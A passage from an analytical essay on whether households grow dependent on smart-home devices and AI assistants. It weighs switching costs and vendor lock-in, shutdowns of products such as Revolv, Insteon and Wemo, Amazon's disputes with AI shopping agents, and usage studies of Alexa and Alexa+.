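Defenders of the delegation loop reply that all these comparisons are too favourable to AI, because a general assistant can take over judgement as well as single, bounded tasks.

This reply succeeds against the historical comparison, because the appliances Cowan describes mostly carried out tasks that people still chose. It also shows a practical problem with Danaher's advice. A family buying a washing machine can consider once what it is giving up, but a family with a general assistant would have to consider this many times a day, and probably won't.

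The reply doesn't show that people lose judgement in general. Someone who picks one of five suggested dinners is still choosing, and Danaher thinks the serious problem begins only when deferring becomes completely automatic. He also argues that critics like Carr need to show that the damage spreads beyond the outsourced task. The evidence he discusses for this is that people who live with constant distraction find it harder to focus when they need to. That doesn't show whether Marta will judge a mortgage badly because software plans her dinners.

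The other reply is that a good assistant rarely fails visibly enough for people to learn from the mistake, whereas a driver who misreads a paper map learns from ending up in the wrong town.

If an assistant rarely makes mistakes, a family loses little by missing a lesson it seldom needs. Mistakes are a problem when they are both frequent and hidden, like the extra $12. The reply is therefore strong for prices but weak for heating and lighting. A family can still discover a pricing mistake without any visible failure, perhaps because a neighbour mentions what they pay or Joel reads a bank statement. But that relies on luck or on someone deciding to look, and the supermarket has no reason to point out the extra $12.

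## The view that companies rather than habits create the dependence

Marta and Joel still haven't moved to the supermarket that would save them $20 a delivery. Someone who worries about the delegation loop would fear that the couple will forget how to shop, while people who blame companies would point to the 31 items that Marta or Joel would have to retype. The couple's current supermarket decided whether its app would let customers export a list, and it has little reason to make leaving easier.

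This view holds that households stay with a system because of switching costs, which the company selling it largely sets. If so, examining their dependence gives households limited protection. Every January, a family could review everything it delegates and correctly conclude that staying was cheaper.

### Why joining is cheap and leaving is expensive

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the economics of switching costs, which matter when someone buys from a seller repeatedly or needs follow-on products such as repairs. After the first purchase, the seller has some monopoly power over that customer. Sellers expect this, so they compete for new customers with low prices and charge more later, a pattern the paper calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. It is clearest when a seller can charge new and existing customers differently. A supermarket does this with a first-order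 voucher, and a camera maker can do it by charging a subscription for a camera the customer has already installed.

Suppose a home has ten smart plugs and bulbs that work only with one company's app. Replacing them at $40 each would cost $400. Installing the new ones and rebuilding the schedules would take eight hours, which at $20 an hour adds $160. If a rival's service costs $10 a month less, the household recovers its switching cost after

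$560 / $10 = 56 months

If a company charges $10 a month more than its rival, a customer who switches needs 56 months to recover the cost of switching. Many people don't know whether they will still live in the same flat by then. The company can therefore charge the extra $10 and keep every customer who plans less than 56 months ahead.

Much of the $560 depends on how the company designed its products.

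| What the company allows | Devices to replace | Hours of work | Switching cost | Months to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices work only with its own app | 10 | 8 | $560 | 56 |
| Same, but customers can export schedules | 10 | 2 | $440 | 44 |
| Devices also work with a rival's app | 0 | 8 | $160 | 16 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | $40 | 4 |

The household has the same habits and skills in every row, but in the last row it could leave and be better off by summer.

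By the same calculation, if retyping the list takes an hour, Marta and Joel's switching cost is $20, which they would recover with the first delivery. They have stayed for much longer than that, so the cost of leaving can't be the whole explanation. The company created the small nuisance of retyping the list, but it keeps them from leaving only because, through inattention, they never get round to dealing with it. The theory of lock-in therefore explains the ten closed devices better than it explains the grocery order.

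Even when leaving a system is expensive, competition can offset the extra monthly charges. Suppose a household keeps a system for 36 months and the company charges $10 a month more than the service costs to run, for a total of $360. If several companies compete for that household, they may each take up to $360 off the price of the starter kit. With the full discount, the household pays no more in total than if the monthly price had only covered the running cost.

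Farrell and Klemperer describe simple models in which this happens, but they think markets usually work less well. A very cheap kit encourages people to buy more devices than they would at full price, and the high monthly fee later may make them cancel a service that was worth having. Companies may also spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, or compete less hard for each other's customers. In theory, switching costs can raise or lower average prices, depending largely on what buyers expect, but Farrell and Klemperer think an increase is more likely.

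First-time buyers can sometimes benefit. If an established company has to charge everyone the same price, it may keep that price high for its existing customers and let smaller companies win the new ones. Someone buying a first smart plug could then get a good deal from a smaller company, while neighbours locked in to the established one keep paying the higher price.

Buyers can demand a discount for future costs only if they can foresee those costs, and makers of connected devices give them little help. In November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, published a survey of the web pages for 184 connected products. The staff couldn't find out how long the maker would supply software updates for 163 (89%) of them. If a $50 plug will work for ten years and a $40 plug for three, a buyer without that information can't tell which is the better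 deal.

### What happened when companies switched services off

The Revolv hub cost $299 and let people control lights, locks, thermostats and sound systems from one app. *FTC's Revolv investigation*, a blog post, notes that the hub came with a "lifetime subscription". The thermostat maker Nest bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In February 2016, Nest announced that the hub and its app would stop working on May 15.

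Nest told Fortune (2016) that it had given 75 days' notice of the shutdown and would consider compensation case by case. Few people paid attention until April, when Arlo Gilbert, who used a Revolv hub for his lights and music, published an angry essay. Nest then offered full refunds. According to a letter the FTC (2016) sent Nest that July, the actual shutdown was on June 19. FTC staff had been concerned that reasonable buyers would not expect a company to make their hub unusable, and that doing so would cause buyers substantial harm they couldn't avoid. The staff closed the case without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was refunding customers, but added that closing it did not mean Nest had obeyed the law.

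Insteon's hubs stopped working on Friday, April 15, 2022, with no notice to customers. In *Insteon is down and may not be coming back*, Higginbotham (2022) reported being unable to reach the company by phone or email. Insteon later explained that it was in financial difficulty and that a sale it expected in March had fallen through, according to Rogerson (2022) in *Insteon shuts down leaving smart home users stranded*. Its devices could still communicate with each other inside the home, but the app no longer worked, so owners could not easily change settings or add equipment. In June the hubs suddenly came back online after a group of users took over the company, as Rogerson (2022) reported in *Insteon is back following takeover by users*.

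In July 2025, Belkin emailed owners of its Wemo plugs and switches that support would end on January 31, 2026, giving them more than six months' notice. 9to5Google's *Belkin pulls the plug on Wemo smart home products* quotes the email. The app, remote access and links to voice assistants would all stop working. *Belkin Is Ending Support for Most Wemo Smart Home Devices* (Kantra, 2025) explains that schedules and rules would stop too, although a plug might still turn on by hand.

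Owners who had connected their devices to HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system, could keep using them through it, and 9to5Mac's *PSA* (2026) reminded readers of this exception in the final week. T3's *Belkin ends support for Wemo smart home devices* counted only four compatible models, while AppleInsider thought most of the range produced after 2021 would qualify. Belkin offered partial refunds, but only for devices still under warranty.

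When Google ended support for the first two generations of its Nest Learning Thermostat on October 25, 2025, owners could no longer control them by phone, but the dial on the wall and the saved schedules still worked. In the US, Google offered these owners $130 off its newest model, which made it cheaper to stay with Google than to switch to another brand.

CE Pro's *Insteon Down* (2022) adds Iris, Staples Connect and Wink to the list of failures and concludes that people are better off with professionally installed systems. CE Pro is a trade publication for professional installers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The list still suggests that shutdowns are a normal risk in this market.

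These shutdowns support the company view less than they seem to, because a shutdown forces out the customers that lock-in is supposed to keep. Insteon's users, whom Higginbotham described as "a vocal and pretty satisfied bunch", were the sort of captive customers who are supposed to be valuable to a seller, yet Insteon still ran out of money. The shutdowns do show that a company can choose when households must pay to switch. A family that has to replace ten closed devices pays the $560 and may not get a cheaper service in return.

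The removal test also gives a milder result than the angry reactions suggest. A Revolv owner whose lamps still had switches could turn on a light as easily as a neighbour who had never bought the hub. The owner had lost $299, at least until the refund, and some hours of setup, but was little worse at lighting a room, so this was mostly a bad purchase rather than dependence. Henrik would be in a different position if his voice-controlled lamp ran on an old Wemo plug behind the bed. The lamp would have stopped responding to his voice on January 31, 2026, and he wouldn't be able to reach the plug's button in the dark.

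On October 20, 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, the cloud division that rents computing power to other companies, temporarily stopped many Alexa speakers and Ring doorbells from responding. Some owners of Eight Sleep's connected mattress covers could not change the temperature of their beds. Eight Sleep then added a way to control the covers over Bluetooth when the cloud is down. Buying different brands may not protect a household from such outages, because several brands can rely on the same cloud provider.

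A company can also change a product that still works. Until March 28, 2025, people in the US with certain Echo speakers could set the speaker to turn their speech into text at home, so that Amazon received the text but not the recording. Amazon removed this setting because it wanted to add generative AI features that needed its cloud. Owners who had bought the speaker partly for that setting could accept the change or stop using Alexa. This is a small example of a problem that Farrell and Klemperer describe. They point out that buyers and sellers with high switching costs are really trading a long stream of services, while their contracts often cover only the present.

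### How AI agents could make leaving harder

An assistant that has handled a family's shopping for four years may have a record of which yoghurt the daughter refuses to eat and how often the family runs out of rice. That record helps it choose well, and a rival would start without it. Fortune (2025) reported that retailers have long guarded purchase histories to keep an edge over competitors. Modern Retail (2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that other companies' agents lack "any personalization data or any shopping history" and often get prices or product details wrong.

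This record is worth less for groceries than people might assume. Suppose Marta and Joel switch to the cheaper supermarket, and its assistant makes two $3 mistakes per delivery while it learns their tastes. They would still be $14 better off each time, and would make up for the hour of retyping by the second delivery. The record would matter more if the savings were smaller, or if the mistakes were more serious, as they would be for someone with a severe allergy.

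Bundling can make leaving more expensive even when no data is involved. Amazon first priced Alexa+ at $19.99 a month for people without Prime, its delivery and streaming subscription. Prime cost $14.99 a month and included the assistant. At those prices, a family that cancelled Prime but kept the assistant would pay $5 more a month and lose Prime's delivery and streaming benefits. Farrell and Klemperer call the costs of buying different things from different suppliers "shopping costs", and think they encourage companies to sell a full range of products. A family that wants groceries from one company and an assistant from another has to manage two accounts, and may also have to pay more.

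Amazon told investors that people who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates, according to Customer Experience Dive (2026). This fits the idea that each product helps sell the other, but people who try Alexa+ may already be more likely to want Prime. The figure also covers sign-ups, not cancellations. To show lock-in, Amazon would have to publish how many members cancel and whether Alexa+ users who want to leave are less likely to do so.

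The clearest dispute over who controls these choices began in September 2026, when Meta launched its agent Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, but asks for approval before buying anything. On September 20, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had shut Muse out of its store. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

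Amazon objected that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that the agent does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. It also alleged that Muse scrapes account data, and argued that agents bypass its personalised pages and so show people products without taking their history into account. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app and argued that such services should respect a business's decision about whether to take part.

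Meta did not answer journalists' questions about the block. It had already addressed the security concern in its launch statement, where it promised that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Amazon and Meta could both be right. Meta does keep the login details, as Amazon suspects, but it stores them on a dedicated cloud computer and lets the agent use them without seeing them. Whether this is dangerous depends on how secure the storage is.

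In *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, Gruber (2026) says it seems normal for a shop to cut off unauthorised software, and suspects that Meta keeps other companies' agents out of Facebook and Instagram. But Amazon would not stop a human assistant from buying something for an employer, and Gruber asks how Muse is different, apart from being an AI. One difference is that a single company's agent could visit the store for millions of people and collect data on what they all buy. Gruber thinks this is what Amazon really wants to prevent.

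A US court had recently sided with the customer in a similar case. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping tool logged in to customers' Amazon accounts and, Amazon alleged, disguised its requests as ordinary browsing. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that a judge granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, but it never took effect while Perplexity appealed. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under anti-hacking laws, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

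MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported that the court also warned that a ban "would impair consumer choice". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on September 10. Ten days later Amazon blocked Muse, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin notes that Amazon relied on contract law in both cases. The ruling limits what Amazon can call hacking but doesn't require Amazon to let every agent shop in its store.

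Amazon's block on Muse links the choice of shop to the choice of agent. Muse users can still buy from Amazon themselves, so they lose no essential service, but a family that wants an agent to compare Amazon's prices with other shops' and then place the order may have to use Amazon's own. Constantin (2026) reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* that Jassy expects Amazon's assistant to become the main agent people use in its store, and argues that it already has each customer's purchase history, address and payment details. Jassy also thinks few people shop through outside agents because those agents still don't work well. That may be true, but Amazon contributes to the problem by keeping them out.

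The block may not last. Jassy told investors in the same call that Amazon expects to work with general-purpose agents, and he had made a similar prediction a year earlier, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to 'find ways' to partner* (2025). Amazon may be keeping agents out while it negotiates better terms. If so, the family's choice of agent will depend on a deal between two companies in which the family has no part.

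### What makes it easier to leave

Since Revolv, it has become easier to keep devices while changing the company that controls them. Matter, a standard that Amazon, Apple, Google and many device makers released in 2022, lets a plug or bulb work with any of their systems, or several at once. It also lets devices communicate within the home instead of through each maker's cloud. A household with ten Matter plugs would be in the third row of the table above, with a switching cost of $160 instead of $560. It would still have to rebuild its schedules, because Matter carries commands between devices but does not move routines from one app to another. Some special features also work only in the maker's app.

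Software that runs entirely in the home gives people more control. When Insteon collapsed, Home Assistant (2022), a free smart-home program, told stranded customers that it could connect to their hubs and that "no one can remotely shut it down". Those customers could keep using their hardware. But someone has to install the program, keep it updated and fix it when it breaks. If only one person in the family knows how, the family relies on that person instead of a company.

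Simple manual controls may protect more households than either of these, because people can use them without understanding standards or reading announcements. The old Nest thermostats still have a dial, and an ordinary lamp with a smart bulb still has its switch. Households lose this protection when a product has no manual control, or when someone has thrown away the old device that had one.

Using several providers can help too. Wemo owners who had also set up HomeKit kept their automation, while those who used only Belkin's app lost it. But two services may fail together if they share a cloud provider, as the AWS outage showed. A second system also takes work to maintain, and many families will not do that work for something they rarely need.

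The European Union has tried to reduce lock-in by law. Since September 12, 2025, its Data Act has given people the right to get the data their connected devices generate and to have the maker share it with another company. Joel could use this to take four winters of heating data to a new provider. The law bars the largest technology platforms from receiving data this way, so a household can't use it to move its records to Google, for example. Access to data also wouldn't make a dead hub work again, and the law would do little for Marta's grocery list because a supermarket order isn't data from a connected device.

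Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require some of the information that FTC staff found missing. From December 2027, makers will have to tell buyers when security support for a connected product will end, and provide that support for at least five years in most cases. Buyers could then compare support for the $40 plug and the $50 one. The law does not require a company to keep its app or cloud service running. Farrell and Klemperer favour thoughtful policies that promote compatibility, because they think companies probably choose incompatible products too often. But competition between incompatible systems can be fiercer, and a rule that helps people leave may also reduce the discounts companies offer them to join.

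AI agents might do more than any of these laws. Meta suggests that Muse can lower a bill, which often requires finding a better offer or threatening to leave. An agent could copy 31 items from one supermarket to another in minutes, or rebuild a household's schedules in a new app overnight. This would bring the hours in the table close to zero, which gives companies a strong reason to keep outside agents away from their customers.

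A family could then find the agent harder to replace than its supermarket or thermostat. Muse remembers personal details, such as friends' dietary restrictions, and uses them to plan a dinner. Meta promises that people can delete these memories and disconnect any service, but its launch statement includes no promise that they can move the memories to a rival's agent.

### What switching rates would settle

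Some of the best evidence on how this market works comes from the European Commission's inquiry into consumer connected devices, which ended in January 2022 and gathered information from more than 200 companies. Many reported that it was hard to compete with Amazon, Apple and Google, which run the leading voice assistants and also sell their own devices and services. Device makers need their products to work with these assistants to reach customers, so they often have to accept the providers' technical requirements. Respondents also complained about exclusivity, default settings and the amount of data that providers collect about how people use other companies' products.

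The inquiry's findings support the claim that a few companies set many of the terms on which devices work together. But many of the companies that responded were competitors or suppliers of the big three, so they had reasons to complain. The responses also predate current AI assistants. Most importantly, the inquiry examined relations between businesses, and a market can be hard for a new company to enter even if most households are happy with what they have.

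To find out whether households are locked in to a smart-home provider, researchers would need to know how often households switch and why. A low switching rate alone would be weak evidence of lock-in, since households may also stay because they are satisfied or haven't thought about leaving.

A price rise would help separate these groups. Suppose a provider becomes $10 a month more expensive than a rival. Households that plan 36 months ahead could save $360 by leaving. That is more than the $160 cost of switching if their devices work with the rival's app, but less than the $560 cost if their devices are closed. If the company view is right, many more households should leave when their devices are compatible. If habit or inattention keeps them, most should stay in both cases.

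Some makers have used software updates to add Matter to devices that people already owned. Studying these households would test the company view better than comparing people who bought Matter devices with people who did not, because someone who looks for a compatible plug probably cares more about being able to leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 1,000 households with closed devices leave in the year after a price rise, compared with 180 of every 1,000 whose devices became compatible through an update. That would suggest the cost of leaving had held back about 150 households per 1,000. If the second figure were only 40, the company view would be doubtful.

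Where the departing households went would also matter. If most moved to a rival, they had been locked in to one provider but still wanted automation. If many went back to wall switches and handwritten lists, they could evidently manage without automation, which would strengthen the case that offloading corrects itself.

Researchers should also ask the households that stayed which provider they would choose if moving were free and took no time. Households that would choose their current provider are not locked in, however hard it would be to leave. Marta and Joel would probably choose the cheaper supermarket. If the researchers then moved the 31 items for them and the couple still didn't switch, something other than the retyping was keeping them from switching.

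## Whether households hand over more as time passes

The three views predict different things about a household's second and third years with a machine. If the delegation loop is real, Marta and Joel should keep handing over new tasks as the old ones go well. If offloading corrects itself, they should try several things, drop the ones that annoy them and reach a plateau, where they add few new tasks. If companies drive the process, use should jump when a company changes its product or default settings.

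Most studies of older voice assistants found that use levelled off or declined. Amazon says that use of Alexa+ keeps growing where use of the old Alexa levelled off. That may be true, but Amazon's published figures can't show whether households are still adding tasks or have settled at a higher level of use.

### What early owners asked their speakers to do

Amazon and Google let owners see a log of the commands they have given their speakers. For *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), Ammari, Kaye and colleagues obtained these logs from 170 owners and interviewed another 19 people. The figures below come from a summary by Mozilla, whose researchers worked on the study.

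| | Alexa | Google Home |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 82 | 88 |
| Commands | 193,665 | 65,499 |
| Period | May 2015 to August 2017 | September 2016 to July 2017 |
| Average length of a log | 210 days | 110 days |
| Average commands on a day of use | 18.2 | 23.2 |
| Share that controlled devices | about 17% | about 10% |
| Share misheard or not understood | 11% | 17% |

On both systems, people mostly played music, searched for information and controlled devices, usually lights. Little of this handed over any judgement.

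The averages also overstate how much the speakers were used. The commands come to about 11 a day for Alexa and 7 for Google Home when spread over every day in the logs, so many days must have passed without any.

Frank Bentley, one of the researchers, had already published an analysis of the 88 Google Home logs with other colleagues in 2018. Over time, people gave longer commands in some areas as they tried new ways of talking to the speaker, but they explored few new topics. This is weak evidence against the idea that one successful delegation soon leads to others, because the logs covered less than four months on average and a speaker's success at playing music gives people little reason to trust it with the family budget.

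Sciuto and colleagues studied people who had owned a smart speaker for 368 days on average. *The Use of Smart Home Speakers by the Elderly* (Purao, Hao and Meng, 2021) reports that these households experimented at first, then quickly settled into giving about the same number of commands each week. Sciuto's team recruited the participants from an online forum about their speaker, and most were men in their thirties or younger. People who join such a forum are probably keener than most owners, yet even their use levelled off.

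The same study found that households with more connected devices gave more commands to control them. Use might therefore rise after each new purchase and then level off. But a comparison between households can't establish that new devices cause the increase, because people who like giving voice commands may also buy more devices.

### Who stopped, and why

Knight's *Amazon has a serious Alexa user retention issue* reports that in some years, 15% to 25% of new Alexa users were no longer active in their second week. The figures come from internal Amazon documents from 2018 to 2021, which Bloomberg described in 2021. They involved holiday sales, so many of these people may have received a speaker as a gift they never wanted.

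According to another memo, from 2019, new users found half of the features they would ever use within three hours. Amazon replied that this figure dated from 2016 and was no longer accurate, as reported in Voicebot's *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest*. Amazon also said that the vast majority of customers who register a device are still active a month later and beyond. That is compatible with the other documents, since 75% to 85% of users could fairly be called a vast majority.

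The three-hour figure is weaker evidence of a plateau than it seems, even for 2016. A family might discover music, timers and the weather forecast on the first evening, then start using the speaker to lock the front door, reorder coffee and manage the calendar over the next two years. That family would have found half the features it uses within three hours, but handed over most of the important tasks later.

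For *Alexa is a Toy*, Trajkova and Martin-Hammond held focus groups with 38 residents of a retirement community with sites in Maryland, Washington and Virginia. Thirty-six had volunteered to try an Echo and had owned one for at least a year through a programme that the community paid for. Of these, seven used it every day, 24 used it only a little and five had stopped. The other two residents had never adopted one.

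These volunteers were mostly well educated and comfortable with computers, and they had joined the programme intending to use the Echo. Over time, many struggled to find anything essential for it to do. One resident preferred to check the weather on an iPhone because it also showed the days ahead. Residents often said they could easily do the same things another way without the Echo, so by the removal test they were hardly dependent on it.

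A resident with poor eyesight was an exception. He asked the Echo for the time and the day's events because he could no longer see the clock or read the community's newsletter. A neighbour with good eyesight who uses the Echo for the weather might give it just as many commands, but would lose far less without it.

Some residents avoided the device because they wanted to keep doing things for themselves. One thought that Alexa could be "an unfortunate thing" for people who wanted to stay independent. Others cut back because of someone they lived with. A man moved the speaker from the bedroom to his study because his wife worried about privacy, and a woman switched hers on only when her husband was out. In a shared home, anyone who dislikes the arrangement can slow the delegation loop, which its defenders describe as a process in one person's mind.

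Purao and colleagues recorded commands directly to avoid relying on unreliable memories. They installed Echo speakers in the homes of eight people over 65 near Boston. One person later dropped out, and they collected logs from the other seven for 178 to 413 days. Monthly use peaked in the first few months and then declined in all but one home.

The decline was uneven. One person stopped using the speaker for 92 days and then started again. In the exceptional home, use rose slowly, and the two longest unbroken runs of use, 40 and 45 days, came near the end. Seven homes are too few to show how common either pattern is, but a falling average can hide someone who is using the speaker more and more.

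*Interacting with Alexa* (2026) describes another person whose use did not fade, a participant with Down syndrome whose commands the researchers followed for nine months. After an interruption, the participant used Alexa more than in any earlier month. Most of the commands were for entertainment and practical everyday support, and only a few were for controlling the home. This is a single case, but along with the resident who couldn't see the clock, it suggests that use lasts longest where the device does something the person would otherwise find difficult.

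For everyone else, whether a better assistant would change anything depends on why they stopped. Long and Chilton (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers*, interviewed 15 users and identified four main causes of non-use. Talking to the speaker was often slower than it should have been, it couldn't handle complex tasks, people had trouble discovering what it could do, and they were disappointed because they expected a humanlike assistant.

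A language model could plausibly reduce all four problems. The old plateau may therefore have had more to do with what the assistants could do than with what people were willing to hand over. If so, studies from before 2025 are a poor guide to where households will stop with Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. But the resident who wanted to stay independent and the wife who didn't want a microphone in the bedroom would still object to a better assistant.

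### What a count of commands leaves out

All these logs have a serious weakness as evidence about delegation. Once a household sets a task to run automatically, nobody has to ask for it, so the task can drop out of a count of commands just as the delegation becomes more complete.

Suppose Marta tells a speaker to turn the hall light on and off every evening. That is 14 commands a week. Then she sets up a routine that does both at fixed times. Her commands for the light drop to zero, and a researcher reading the log might conclude that she had lost interest. In fact, she has handed over more than before, because she no longer has to notice that it is getting dark. The rest of the household would look like this:

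| Delegation | Commands in a typical week | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Henrik's lamp | 14 | Turns on and off when he asks at night |
| Hall light on a routine | 0 | Turns on and off every evening |
| Heating schedule | 0 | Changes the temperature morning and night |
| Repeat grocery order | 0 | Buys 31 items every second Thursday |

From the log, the family appears to own only one voice-controlled lamp. The problem would get worse if Alexa began ordering groceries ahead of time, as Amazon's head of devices suggested to Fortune (2025), because nobody would need to ask for them. This could not have happened in the seven homes near Boston, where the researchers had disabled shopping to protect people's privacy. Participants therefore couldn't hand over one of the tasks most likely to create dependence.

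Logs can also exaggerate use. Ammari and colleagues' figures include commands that the smart speaker misheard, so someone who has to ask three times for the kitchen light adds three entries. In the logs that Purao and colleagues collected, a person who paused after saying "Alexa" could produce two entries for one request. About 29% of the 6,833 entries contained only the wake word.

Abandonment figures are hard to interpret for a different reason. People can drop a device without taking back the task. The resident who stopped asking Alexa for the weather asked a phone instead, and was just as reliant on a machine for the forecast. Abigail Barnes, the Londoner who put her speaker in a drawer, took back the task of turning off the lights. Both would count as lost users in Amazon's documents.

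To tell these cases apart, researchers need to track the task as well as the device. In a 2013 study, Julia Fink and colleagues followed nine households for six months after each received a robot vacuum, and also tracked how people used their other cleaning tools. Records like these show whether a family that stops running the robot has gone back to an ordinary vacuum cleaner or is cleaning less. Nine homes are too few to give a reliable abandonment rate, and robot vacuums were much cruder then, but the method would suit any household task.

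People's own accounts can fill some of the gaps in logs, but *He Is Just Like Me* (2020), a study of long-term smart speaker use by parents and children, warns that people can be inaccurate when they describe how their behaviour has changed. The study therefore combined several methods. For example, a log could show that a family stopped asking for the hall light in March, and an interview could establish that someone set up a routine for it at that time.

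### What Amazon says about Alexa+

Moz Thomas, who directs Prime benefits worldwide at Amazon, told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* in March 2026 that Alexa use had typically plateaued "after an initial honeymoon phase". With Alexa+, Thomas said, interactions were still growing every week and customers were talking to Alexa twice as much as before. Thomas explained the difference by saying that people lose interest in a new technology when it can't get anything done for them.

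Amazon has given similar figures at other times. GeekWire reported in February, when Alexa+ became available to everyone in the US, that customers had conversed with it two to three times as much as with the original Alexa during early access. Amazon (2026) put the figure at "more than twice as much" in its own announcement. In October, when Amazon announced its latest speakers, it said that hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences" and talking to Alexa two to three times more.

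The multiple barely moved between February and October, though it would probably have risen if each customer's use had kept growing every week. This suggests, but only weakly, that use settled at a new, higher plateau. A range of two to three leaves room for a good deal of growth, and customers who joined later may have been less enthusiastic than those who joined early.

The claim of weekly growth is even harder to interpret, because Amazon doesn't say whether it means all customers together or the average customer. Suppose 1,000 households join every week. Each makes 30 requests in its first week, when the assistant is new, and 10 a week after that.

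| Week | Households | Total requests | Average per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 50,000 | 17 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 120,000 | 12 |

The total rises every week, although no household increases its use. An average per household would avoid this error, but it can also mislead if households stop using the assistant. If half of the households make 20 requests a week and half make four, the average is 12. If all the lighter users then switch the assistant off, the average among the remaining households is 20, even though none of them is making more requests.

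Amazon's comparison with the old Alexa has a similar problem. Amazon says that during early access, millions of people "quickly reached out asking for access". Those people probably already used Alexa more than most, or had more ideas about what to do with it. Comparing each person's use with their own past use, rather than with that of everyone on the old version, would partly solve this, but Amazon hasn't explained which comparison it made.

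The phrase "new Alexa experiences" is also ambiguous. It could include Alexa for Shopping, which Constantin reported more than 400 million customers used in a year. If so, the hundreds of millions might include people who typed a question about a kettle into Amazon's shopping app but have no assistant at home.

Large totals are also hard to interpret when Amazon leaves out the number of homes. At the Japanese launch in October, an Amazon manager said that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan in the past year (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). The manager said only that "millions" of customers used Alexa. The total would average about 3.6 actions a day per home across 2 million homes, but less than one across 8 million.

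### Whether more conversation means more delegation

Even if each household does talk to Alexa+ twice as much, it may not have handed over twice as many tasks. Alexa+ can hold a conversation, so a request for a recipe may lead to four follow-up questions about what is in the fridge, which would make five interactions for one task.

Many of the new conversations also have little to do with running a home. Thomas told Modern Retail that most people on the Alexa website were sharing opinions, making personal decisions, brainstorming or generating text, while people with Echo speakers more often made quick, practical requests, such as to play music or order household essentials. Asking for advice on a personal decision may well create dependence, but it isn't household automation.

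Some of Amazon's claims are more relevant to the worry about Marta's dinners. According to Thomas, people use Alexa+ for recipes five times as much as they used the classic version, and complete three times as many purchases on their devices. Recipes involve the kind of judgement that people can lose through lack of practice. But the starting number may have been small. If the average customer used to ask for two recipes a year, they would now ask for ten, and would still plan almost every dinner without Alexa.

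Tasks that households delegate once and leave running would be better evidence that they hand over more with time. Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* mentions that Alexa+ users have been using smart-home devices more, including by creating routines. A routine keeps running, so a family that adds one a month and cancels none will hand over more each month even if it talks to the speaker less. The number of routines still active after a year would be far more useful than the number created, because people can now set one up with a single sentence and may forget or cancel it just as quickly.

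Amazon has reasons to make growth look strong, because it wants Alexa+ to attract people to Prime and it sells advertising inside the assistant. In June, Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) announced adverts that let people buy without leaving the advert. These incentives don't make the engagement figures false. Amazon has the best data on whether households hand over more to voice assistants, but it chooses which parts to publish.

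### Upgrades that nobody asked for

Some of the growth in Alexa+ use began with Amazon's decision to upgrade Prime members automatically, which was under way in January 2026. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* reported that members could not opt out beforehand but could return to the old assistant by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Consumer Reports noted that buyers of the latest Echo devices also received Alexa+ automatically.

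Automatic upgrades affect the engagement figures, because a person whose speaker changed overnight becomes an Alexa+ user by setting a timer. They also support the view that companies cause much of the increase in what households hand over. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* reports that many people noticed the change only when Alexa's voice or behaviour seemed different. They hadn't considered whether they wanted a more capable assistant. The upgrade alone did not make them more dependent, since they could still use it only for timers, but it removed one occasion on which they might have considered that question.

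The complaints that followed were mostly about consent. TechRepublic found that people on Reddit wanted a way to refuse the upgrade altogether, and that some also reported delays and trouble with basic commands. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* describes complaints about unsolicited responses and a feeling of being monitored. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) reported that one person who went back to the old version claimed to have been "flooded with ads".

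Complaints like these show why some people leave, but not how many do. Satisfied users rarely start a thread about their speaker, and many annoyed users don't either. An opt-out rate would help, though it wouldn't separate people who dislike the new assistant from people who object to how they got it.

Martin Thalberg's complaint is more informative than most because he had been a satisfied Alexa user for years. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he describes using several Echo devices for lights, timers, alarms, the shopping list and the radio. He found the old Alexa limited but useful. He switched Alexa+ off in annoyance after a week because he felt Amazon had spoiled features that already worked.

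Under the delegation loop, years of good results should have made Thalberg readier than most to hand over more, but he wanted the same few jobs done reliably. He suspects many people bought Alexa for the same reason, as a remote control for the home. Reviewers disagree about the new assistant, Alexa+. The Consumer Reports reviewer, who had used it since October 2025, found it much better than the old one, particularly for controlling a smart home, despite some strange glitches.

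### Which data would settle the question

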